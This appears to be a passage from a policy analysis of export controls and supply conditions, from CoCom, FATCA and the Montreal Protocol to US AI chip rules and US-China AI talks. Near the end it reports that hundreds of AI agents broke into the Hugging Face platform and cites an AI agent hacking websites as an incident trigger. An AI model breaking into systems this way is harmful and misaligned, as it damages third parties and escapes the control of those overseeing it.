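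One of three lessons Lind and Mastanduno draw from CoCom's history is that controls tend to grow until they become hard to enforce. This happens because almost any technology with civilian uses can also help an army, politicians punish officials for allowing too much, and each foreign crisis gives governments a reason to ban something else. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

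This is only a tendency. CoCom made large cuts to its list of controlled exports in 1954 and 1958. In January 1988, its 16 members agreed to trim the list again while tightening enforcement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

Lind and Mastanduno also conclude that controls did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal them. The CIA estimated that about 75% of the Soviets' militarily significant Western technology came from intelligence operations. That figure is weak evidence of how well the embargo worked, because it leaves out what the Soviets tried and failed to get. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. They accept that the controls plausibly delayed the Soviets, but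 Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on the Soviet economy's struggle to use and spread the technology it obtained.

Cold War export controls also caused quarrels between suppliers. In 1981 the United States restricted equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to punish the USSR for martial law in Poland, and applied the restrictions to European firms as well. European governments told the firms to ignore the order and honour their contracts. Suppliers also copied one another's lapses. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

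CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland joined its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. They kept controlling sensitive exports after the embargo ended, although by then they also had their own reasons to do so. Three of them joined the European Union in 1995 and came under its common export rules.

### The American tax law that became everyone else's standard

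In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans hiding money abroad. The act required foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service. If a bank refused, and its government had no agreement with Washington, payers in the United States had to withhold 30% of certain payments to it, as GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) explains. A bank earning $40 million a year in interest on American bonds, for example, would lose $12 million.

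A bank could avoid this by selling its American investments, but for a large international bank that would cost far more than the reporting. The threat was also unusually believable because the law set the penalty, so no president had to decide whether to punish a friendly country's banks.

Many banks could not comply until their governments changed the law, because handing over customers' details would have broken secrecy laws at home. In 2012 five large European countries agreed with the US Treasury on an approach in which banks would report to their own country's tax authority, which would send the information to Washington. According to the Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, every country with internationally active banks eventually made a FATCA agreement with the US government.

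Those promises made it harder for tax havens to refuse other countries. Once a tax haven had changed its secrecy laws for the United States, it could no longer tell France or Germany that those laws prevented it from sharing information. European Union law added to the pressure on Luxembourg and Austria, because a member can't deny other members the cooperation it gives an outside country.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development then drew up a multilateral version, the Common Reporting Standard, based largely on the FATCA agreements. On 29 October 2014, 51 governments signed an agreement in Berlin to exchange account information automatically, according to *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*. About 50 more joined later, including all the traditional tax havens.

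The United States never adopted the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), though more than 100 countries had by 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2022). It sends some data to its FATCA partners, but less than it receives. As a result, the United States became a more attractive place to hide money, even though it had broken down bank secrecy elsewhere. After the American threat, foreigners' holdings in tax havens fell relative to their holdings in other countries, and the difference is larger when those other countries include the United States. *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that GAO considered whether the country should join and did not recommend it.

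It is hard to say how much of this FATCA caused. Much of the demand for a general rule came from European governments, which had wanted to tax hidden accounts for years and were short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. But they had not overcome the tax havens' resistance before FATCA, so the American threat probably mattered a great deal. FATCA also gave them a method and removed one of the havens' excuses for refusing.

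The standard seems to have helped reduce tax evasion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* cites an estimate by Ahrens and Bothner that the two schemes together cut evasion by 67%, although their study could not separate the effects. GAO found that American officials had trouble matching banks' reports to tax returns because taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong. Some banks avoided American customers, and approved renunciations of US citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, an increase GAO attributes partly to such difficulties.

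Banks still find it very hard to do without American finance, so nobody knows whether FATCA would survive if that changed. The Common Reporting Standard is more likely to survive because its members exchange information with one another, and each would lose revenue if the system broke down.

### The ozone treaty's limits on trade

The 1987 Montreal Protocol included a supply condition from the start. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The negotiators worried that production would move to countries that stayed out, so Article 4 restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members.

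Members first had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, within a year of the treaty taking effect on 1 January 1989. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 banned exports of them to non-members starting in 1993. That year, members also stopped importing certain products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose a source of the chemicals and many customers for its factories.

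The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No member would therefore have to enforce a boycott alone, and the boycott would cover a large part of the market from the start. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing a meeting of the members that it was keeping to the treaty's limits, so countries knew what they had to do and what they would get for doing it.

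The countries making the demand accepted it themselves. The United States and Western Europe produced most of the world's CFCs and agreed to cut their own use first. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

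Money, extra time and the trade restrictions all made joining more attractive, so it is difficult to separate their effects. China and India had criticised the original terms as unfair, and the fund met much of that objection. For a country such as South Korea, which exported manufactured goods and joined in 1992, losing foreign markets was a more obvious concern. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions made joining the better choice for the remaining countries once enough others had joined. If he is right, the threat of restrictions was very effective even though members hardly ever had to carry it out, so there is little direct evidence of its effect, as with nuclear sanctions.

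Companies helped sustain the treaty's limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Once a firm had invested in new chemicals, it had good reason to want its competitors held to the same limits. Having replacements available also made the treaty cheaper for governments than a limit on something with no good substitute.

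Members could enforce the treaty only to a limited extent. The treaty raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 the members decided this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. Smuggling was common in the 1990s. Scientists later detected new emissions of one banned CFC, with much of the increase coming from eastern China. The emissions fell after the scientists published their findings in 2018.

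By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, leaving no non-members for the trade restrictions to apply to. The limits on CFCs stayed in force. In 2016 the members agreed to cut another group of chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons, and to ban trade in them with countries outside the new agreement from 2033.

### Comparing the five

The scores below are judgements based on the period when the supplier was trying to establish its condition. "Supplier unity" means how far those who could supply a good substitute applied the same terms.

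| Case | Dependence | Contingency | Supplier unity | Did the supplier bind itself? | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite launches | High until Ariane flew | High: no commercial use, or no launch | High in the West, where NASA had no rival | Slightly: it kept the final decision | No: Washington itself dropped it |
| Supercomputers | Moderate and falling quickly | Low for India, which waited two years | High for complete machines, low for parts | No | No: ordinary machines passed the threshold |
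| CoCom and the neutral countries | High | High once the Gold Card existed | Moderate: members cheated and quarrelled | Partly: a statute promised equal treatment | Partly: export controls outlived the embargo |
| Banking | High | High: the law set the penalty | High: one country controlled access | No: it stayed out of the common standard | Yes, but American control is still strong |
| Ozone | Moderate: China and India made their own CFCs | High, and written into the treaty | High after the main producers joined | Yes | Yes |

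Dependence alone did not make a rule last. France and West Germany accepted NASA's terms because they had no good alternative. But the terms shut them out of a business they wanted to enter, and they had the money and engineers to stop relying on NASA. Foreign banks were at least as dependent, but their governments could use the same reporting system to collect their own taxes.

A supplier doesn't always have to follow the rule it promotes. The United States stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard, but the rule spread because other governments held one another to it. An AI safety rule would be harder to spread this way if the country that stayed out had the most capable models.

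Five cases can disprove a simple claim, but they can't show how often supply conditions succeed. People remember Symphonie and the Montreal Protocol because the results were striking. Fewer histories cover conditions that buyers quietly accepted or ignored. Knowing that a buyer gave in also makes it easy to call its dependence "high". With five cases and five features, several explanations will fit equally well.

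The cases are not fully independent. The United States led four of the attempts and had a large part in the ozone treaty, and the supercomputer controls grew out of the same Cold War system as CoCom. A smaller or less trusted supplier might have had different results under the same conditions. The two clearest successes also gave other governments something they wanted, tax revenue in one case and protection from ultraviolet light in the other. Control of supply may therefore be less effective for a rule that only the supplier wants than these successes suggest.

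## What have states obtained so far by controlling AI chips?

Since 2023 the United States has used its control of chips, and of the technology used to make them, to get export rules, company contracts, investment pledges and political declarations from other countries. Most of its demands were meant to keep advanced computing power away from China. It pressed countries that help produce chips or buy enough of them to pass some on.

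### Dutch and Japanese rules on chip-making machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. American toolmakers feared that foreign rivals would take the business, so Washington asked Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, to impose similar limits. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it.

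Both allies then acted through their own export laws. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its licensing list from 23 July 2023. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines from China since 2019, and from 1 September 2023 it also required licences for the company's better deep-ultraviolet machines, which are one generation behind. Neither country's rules named China.

In return, the two governments mostly kept control of their own exports. Washington claims authority over ASML's machines because they contain American parts. It applied that claim to some older models in October 2023, and a year later the Dutch government put those models under its own licensing. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that the American controls of December 2024 exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment, but not South Korean or Taiwanese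 equipment, from a new rule on foreign-made tools. Countries with comparable controls thus faced fewer American ones, as neutral countries with Gold Cards had in the 1980s.

This arrangement went further than any other in this record in getting other governments to write an American condition into their own law. American pressure was probably not the only cause. Dutch ministers had their own security worries, and the limits were tolerable for ASML, which still made over a third of its sales in China in 2024.

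### Microsoft's contract with G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It needed American licences for advanced chips, and American officials distrusted its ties to China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. G42 had already said it was selling its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

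Microsoft and G42 also signed a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. They described it as a binding commitment to secure, trusted and responsible AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The US government was not a party and couldn't sue, but it could refuse the next licence.

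The United States used that power by supplying chips to the Emirates in stages. Microsoft later disclosed that the Biden administration had licensed it to send the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. Microsoft ran the data centres that received them, so the US government could rely on an American company to monitor how customers used the chips.

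### The Diffusion Rule as a designed lever

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced such one-off deals with published terms for the whole world. Mondaq describes its three kinds of limit, on where chips went, how many went there and who used them. The rule sorted countries into tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, faced almost no limits.
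- About 120 other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states, could import chips up to a cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal.

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a country could import roughly 50,000 of them. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards the cap.

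Companies and governments could get more chips by accepting conditions. A company based in an allied country could pass a single American vetting and then build data centers almost anywhere, as long as it kept at least 75% of its computing power within the allied group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A vetted company from the middle tier got a separate allowance that would have reached about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. All vetted companies had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff, and to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. A middle-tier government could double its national cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

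The offer was quite well designed as a bargain. Buyers could read in advance what they had to do and how many chips they would get for it, so on paper their access depended closely on their conduct. But the offer only mattered to countries that wanted more chips than the cap allowed. A government planning to install 5,000 chips gained nothing by signing an arrangement, whereas the Emirates or India might have gained a great deal. The rule therefore had real influence over perhaps a dozen countries, yet by issuing it Washington showed over a hundred that it did not fully trust them.

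### Why Washington dropped it

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the announcement also complained of the paperwork for industry and the anger of trading partners given "second-tier" status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and allies.

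The tiers had split the European Union's single market, with Germany in the top group and Poland outside it. Nvidia argued that capped buyers would turn to Chinese chips. The timing suggests that chip sales to the Gulf were another reason. President Trump began a tour of the region on the day of the announcement, and his officials were negotiating sales there that would have been awkward to fit under a published cap.

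Critics objected mostly to the ranking of countries and the limits on volume. Few disputed that a large data centre should protect its chips from theft, so we can't tell from the rule's failure whether countries would have accepted the security standards alone.

Dropping the rule also left gaps in the older controls. Quartz (2026) reports that after the announcement Chinese companies may have been able to get advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Officials had announced the repeal but not completed it, and companies could not be sure which earlier requirements still applied. BIS did not issue guidance on the subsidiaries until May 2026.

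### Chips and investment in the Gulf

During the same Gulf tour, the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) presents the campus as the high point of the country's push into AI. According to the White House, the Emirates would bring their security rules closer to American ones, with strong protection against diversion (passing chips on to forbidden users), and would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they built at home. Press reports said the Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42.

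The first licences were much smaller. On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It attached security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in full. That week, Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

Even so, these amounts were large by the standards of the abandoned rule. If each chip counted only as much as the slightly older B200, one company's 35,000 chips would total about 1.26 billion TPP, 60% more than a middle-tier country's basic cap for three years.

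The Gulf states made their promises in political announcements, while the chips came under ordinary American export licences, which Washington can stop issuing much more easily than it could leave a treaty. The Gulf states have become more dependent on these licences as they build, because a half-finished campus with its own power supply is worth little without chips.

### Malaysia's permits and its trade agreement

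Malaysia had no specific export rule for AI chips until July 2025. Baker Botts reports that the US government was scrutinising Malaysia and Thailand more closely after surges in chip shipments, and was drafting new controls on exports to both countries. News of the draft appeared in early July. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead.

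Given the order of events, American pressure is the most likely cause of Malaysia's permit rule. Malaysia issued the rule under its own Strategic Trade Act, so its officials could enforce it in Malaysian courts. But the rule covered only chips that left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips without a permit in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region.

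In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed with the United States on 26 October 2025, Malaysia made a broader promise to align itself with unilateral American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them. This is the closest thing on record to a treaty clause on AI chip controls. However, the pressure on Malaysia came mainly from tariffs. It faced a 19% American tariff and obtained exemptions for a long list of goods.

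In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose such tariffs under the emergency law he had used. A country that had promised to follow American export controls to limit US tariffs on its goods then had less reason to keep that promise.

Malaysia has still continued to add rules. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The power figures would be useful to a government worried about its electricity grid even if the United States had never asked about chips.

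### A threat against digital taxes and rules

Washington has also tried to use chips to pressure other countries over their regulation of American companies. On 25 August 2025 President Trump told countries to remove their digital taxes, and any laws on digital services and markets that he considered discriminatory. He said he would otherwise raise tariffs on their goods and restrict exports of American technology and chips to them.

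Four days earlier, in a joint statement with the United States, the European Union had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to prevent leaks. The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place. Neither side's commitments were legally binding.

The threat gave European officials a reason to doubt that bargain, because a country could meet every security requirement and still lose access to chips over a tax. It also had little visible effect on EU policy. On 5 September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation, which could lead to tariffs, but his response did not involve chips.

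Tariffs were probably a more believable threat than a ban on chip sales to Europe. Tariffs bring in revenue, while under a ban Nvidia and American cloud companies would lose some of their best customers. Canada had already dropped its digital tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks, which shows that American pressure over digital taxes could work without using chips as leverage.

### The draft of March 2026

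In early March 2026, press reports described a Commerce Department draft that would have turned the Gulf bargain into a general policy. Small installations would have had a fairly simple approval process. For purchases of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The draft would have made access conditional on investment, but without the Diffusion Rule's fixed ranking of countries. Rich governments could have met the investment condition easily. A poorer country might have been unable to meet it even with excellent security, although few poor countries would want 200,000 chips. On 13 March the Commerce Department withdrew the draft from review by other agencies. It never became law, and American officials kept negotiating large sales case by case.

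### Pax Silica

While it bargained with individual countries, the State Department was also building a coalition. The coalition, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other things needed for AI. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as signing its declaration at the launch. The Emirates joined early in 2026, and India and Qatar also joined. Digital Policy Alert records ten more signatures at a second summit on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the same day. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

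On 15 November ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure in AI supply chains, and called protecting them "a shared endeavor". The sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage. The members also agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as supply-chain security and the use of AI in industry.

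These are political commitments with no inspections or penalties. Each government promises to cooperate in enforcing its "respective policies", so it can still decide what those policies are. But a shared definition can make later rules easier to write, and the members' public statements would be useful evidence if a general norm against diversion developed.

The State Department also used the initiative to promote light regulation. In June 2026 it published a list of nearly three dozen countries that had signed an accompanying declaration on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The declaration appears to be the AI Opportunity Statement, for which ITIF counts 35 signatories. The number of signatures is weak evidence that control of chips changed anyone's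 policy, because signing required almost nothing of a government and many of the signatories may have favoured light regulation anyway.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

One day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States released a rule adding Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to the list of those needing licences for advanced chips. The rule's stated reason was "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

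Other members of the coalition had problems too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also tightened the terms on which foundries can make advanced chips for outside designers. Israeli designers can't get the status that lets companies from closer allies order such chips freely, so they need individual approval. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved entities, although other law firms' summaries mention only the five countries. The Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 controls, so the change may be the exception rather than the requirement.

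The rule's main target is Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. That is 1.5% of the Diffusion Rule's national cap, though that cap covered all of a country's imports, whoever used the chips. The threshold is also less than half of what a buyer could have ordered under the Diffusion Rule without a licence, as WilmerHale points out. A Malaysian data centre with many thousands of chips can now cross it by renting out a small share of them to one Chinese customer.

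An exporter must ask the data centre who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers and, according to National Law Review, keep records of the answers. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share a workload over a network. When a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of customers might require one.

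Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt, which could benefit Chinese shopping and social media companies. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates new text, images or software. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule contradicts itself, because its introduction suggests that operators serving recommendation systems still need a licence after 90 days.

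Exporters to American-owned recipients in the five listed countries only have to file monthly reports. This makes checking easier for BIS but gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which need a licence. American companies must still observe the limit on Chinese customers.

When BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the authorisation for data centres, which gave foreign operators easier access if they met security standards. BIS will now review applications case by case, so the five governments know which factors it will weigh but not how many licences they would get for doing better on them. Jones Day adds that the Secretary of Commerce can put more countries on the list.

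BIS's authority over cloud services is in doubt because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer that stays where it is doesn't obviously count as either. BIS's answer is to treat a change to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the new licences for data centres already serving Chinese customers would lift. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

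A foreign operator would be unwise to rely on these doubts. The 2018 act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. Under the rule, operators who continue without a licence "may face future export restrictions", so BIS can make it hard for them to buy more chips even if it has no authority over the rental service.

It is also somewhat unclear who makes American policy. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Malaysia had introduced export permits, signed a trade agreement with export-control terms and announced disclosure by data centres, but it still ended up on the list. It might have been treated worse without these steps, but other governments could reasonably conclude that cooperating with one part of the US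 government does not protect them from another.

### Which norms does the record show?

| Arrangement | Main American demand | What the other side got | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | Limits on selling chip-making machines to China | Control of their own licensing | National export rules |
| G42, 2024 | Removal of Chinese equipment, secure use of chips | Microsoft's investment and licensed chips | Contract between companies |
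| Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Security, reporting and investment | Licences for large chip purchases | Political announcements and American licences |
| Malaysia, July 2025 | Control of re-exports | A delay in new American restrictions | Malaysian permit rule |
| European Union, August 2025 | Chip purchases and security requirements | A promise to try to ease exports | Non-binding joint statement |
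| Malaysia, October 2025 | Alignment with American export controls | Tariff exemptions | Trade agreement |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Protection of sensitive technology | Membership and working groups | Political declarations |

The clearest norm is that a country receiving advanced chips should stop them from reaching forbidden users. Malaysia put part of this norm into law, and the San Francisco signatories endorsed it in general terms. It is also spreading through private contracts. Katten advises data-centre owners to ban resale and restricted uses in their contracts and to keep a right to audit customers, and it advises lenders to examine export-control risk before lending. Once banks routinely ask for these checks, operators may have to carry them out even in countries whose governments never adopted the norm.

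But there is still little agreement about which users should be barred. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide under their own laws, as Malaysia does for exports. The remote-access rule instead applies an American list of restricted countries to data centres everywhere. A government might support controls against smuggling but object to being told that it can't rent computers to a Chinese retailer.

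Security standards for data centres have spread less widely. G42 accepted them in a contract and the Gulf buyers accepted them as conditions of their licences, but Washington abandoned the one programme that would have offered every operator the same terms. The Gulf states' promises to invest in the United States are better described as part of the price of the chips. They made these promises because Washington wanted the money, and nothing in the record suggests that they believe chip buyers in general should invest in the seller's country.

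There is no public record of the United States making access to chips conditional on a rule about AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The Diffusion Rule came closest. It offered access in return for safety and security measures, but its detailed requirements covered theft, diversion and the protection of model weights, so a government could have doubled its chip cap without testing any models.

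The G42 contract is harder to judge because the companies have not published its full text, and "responsible" AI could cover some safety practices. In May 2024, a month after the Microsoft deal, G42 also joined other AI companies in making a set of voluntary international safety commitments. No public evidence links those commitments to G42's chip licences, and companies that did not depend on such licences made them too.

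Safety conditions were absent partly because the United States had few safety rules of its own to export. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, including its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Asking Malaysia to require such tests would have meant asking for more than the United States itself required. Another reason is that BIS is an export control agency, whose staff know how to trace shipments but have much less experience evaluating models.

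The investment demands may also have made it harder to add safety conditions. In the worked example of the bargaining inequality, a steady supplier could impose a total burden of up to 28 on a dependent buyer. If the investment demands already impose a burden of 20, a safety rule can add no more than 8.

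## Can chip restrictions bring a rival power into an agreement?

In most of its demands over chips, the United States has told third countries how to keep computing power away from China. Getting China to limit its own AI would be harder but probably more valuable, because few other countries could build the most dangerous systems outside an agreement. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty on the assumption that China and the United States would lead it together. Supporters of such an agreement disagree about whether chip restrictions make China more willing to sign.

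### The case for building a lead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that the United States should gain leverage by building a lead so large that China could see it would lose. The United States would then offer a deal in which China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wanted democracies to restrict their rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment while sharing AI's benefits with a growing coalition, until the remaining rivals were better off joining than competing.

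The reasoning is that a country that expects to win a race has little reason to slow down. Advanced AI takes a great deal of compute, so a country that can't get enough chips should expect to fall further behind. This gives it more reason to accept a limit on both sides, because the limit also holds back the leader. On this view, Washington should not sell China good chips before China has agreed to anything, because the sale would improve China's chances in the race and give away something Washington could have offered in the negotiation.

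According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

The Cold War offers one example of a rival reaching an agreement under pressure and one of a rival refusing despite being far behind. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new medium-range missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy their missiles of this kind. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so pressure alone doesn't explain the agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under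 the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The case that restrictions get in the way

The first objection is that Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to keep China weak, whatever China does. After the November 2026 U.S. rule on remote access to chips, the foreign ministry accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If Chinese leaders believe this, they have little reason to think signing an AI agreement would get them chips.

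Chinese planners may also already assume that American supply can stop at any time. If so, they learn little from a new restriction and place little value on an offer to relax one. They also have good reason to pay for Chinese chips, even inferior ones.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. It adds that a country's gains from AI depend on how widely people use it, often through small models that don't need the best hardware. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a very competitive model much more cheaply than American firms did. It recommends that allies combine several kinds of control, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

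More efficient algorithms don't necessarily close the gap between Chinese and American developers, because an American developer with more chips can use the same methods. Chatham House accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' compute. Smuggling and domestic production are stronger objections to the leverage argument because they supply China with chips.

An offer of American chips gives China less reason to accept a limit on its AI as its alternatives improve. Suppose American chips are worth 20 units more to China than its next-best option, and it would lose 5 units by accepting the limit. China should accept if signing raises its chance of getting the chips by at least 25 percentage points. If better Chinese chips reduce the 20 units to 10, signing has to raise the chance by at least 50 points. If the difference falls below 5, even guaranteed access to the chips wouldn't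 be enough.

Aschenbrenner's argument also works only if China would give up less by accepting a limit as it falls further behind, but it might give up more. A country that expects the gap to keep growing should welcome a freeze, but one that expects to catch up would see the freeze as locking it into second place, as the Soviet Union might have in 1946. So a lot depends on what Chinese leaders privately expect, and public statements are a poor guide to that. American officials often say that China is years behind. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chinese experts said the curbs would not stop the country's steady progress. Each side would have reason to make these claims even if it doubted them.

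### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the previous November. By then the United States had tightened its chip controls twice. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American envoys raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese side protested against "restrictions and pressure". The White House still described the exchange on safety and risk as candid and constructive. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round before Biden left office.

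Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so China was joining an existing position. The commitment was also easy to make, since few leaders would want a machine to launch their missiles. No public evidence indicates that chips were part of the bargain. Within three weeks, Washington had widened its chip controls again and China had banned exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States.

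Xi and President Trump discussed AI again at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue talks on AI, which Trump's officials call "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next round was due by November.

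The channel needs a lot of work before the two governments can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

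Such an attack was easy to imagine by then, because hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. This gave both governments a reason to want a channel unrelated to chip supply.

The summit did not bring the two leaders much closer on limits on AI. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasts Xi's remark that AI should remain "always under human control" with Trump's speech to the United Nations that week, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Washington might therefore have rejected a Chinese offer of binding limits. Both the rival and the country applying the pressure have to want an agreement, but the leverage argument concentrates on making the rival willing.

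### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

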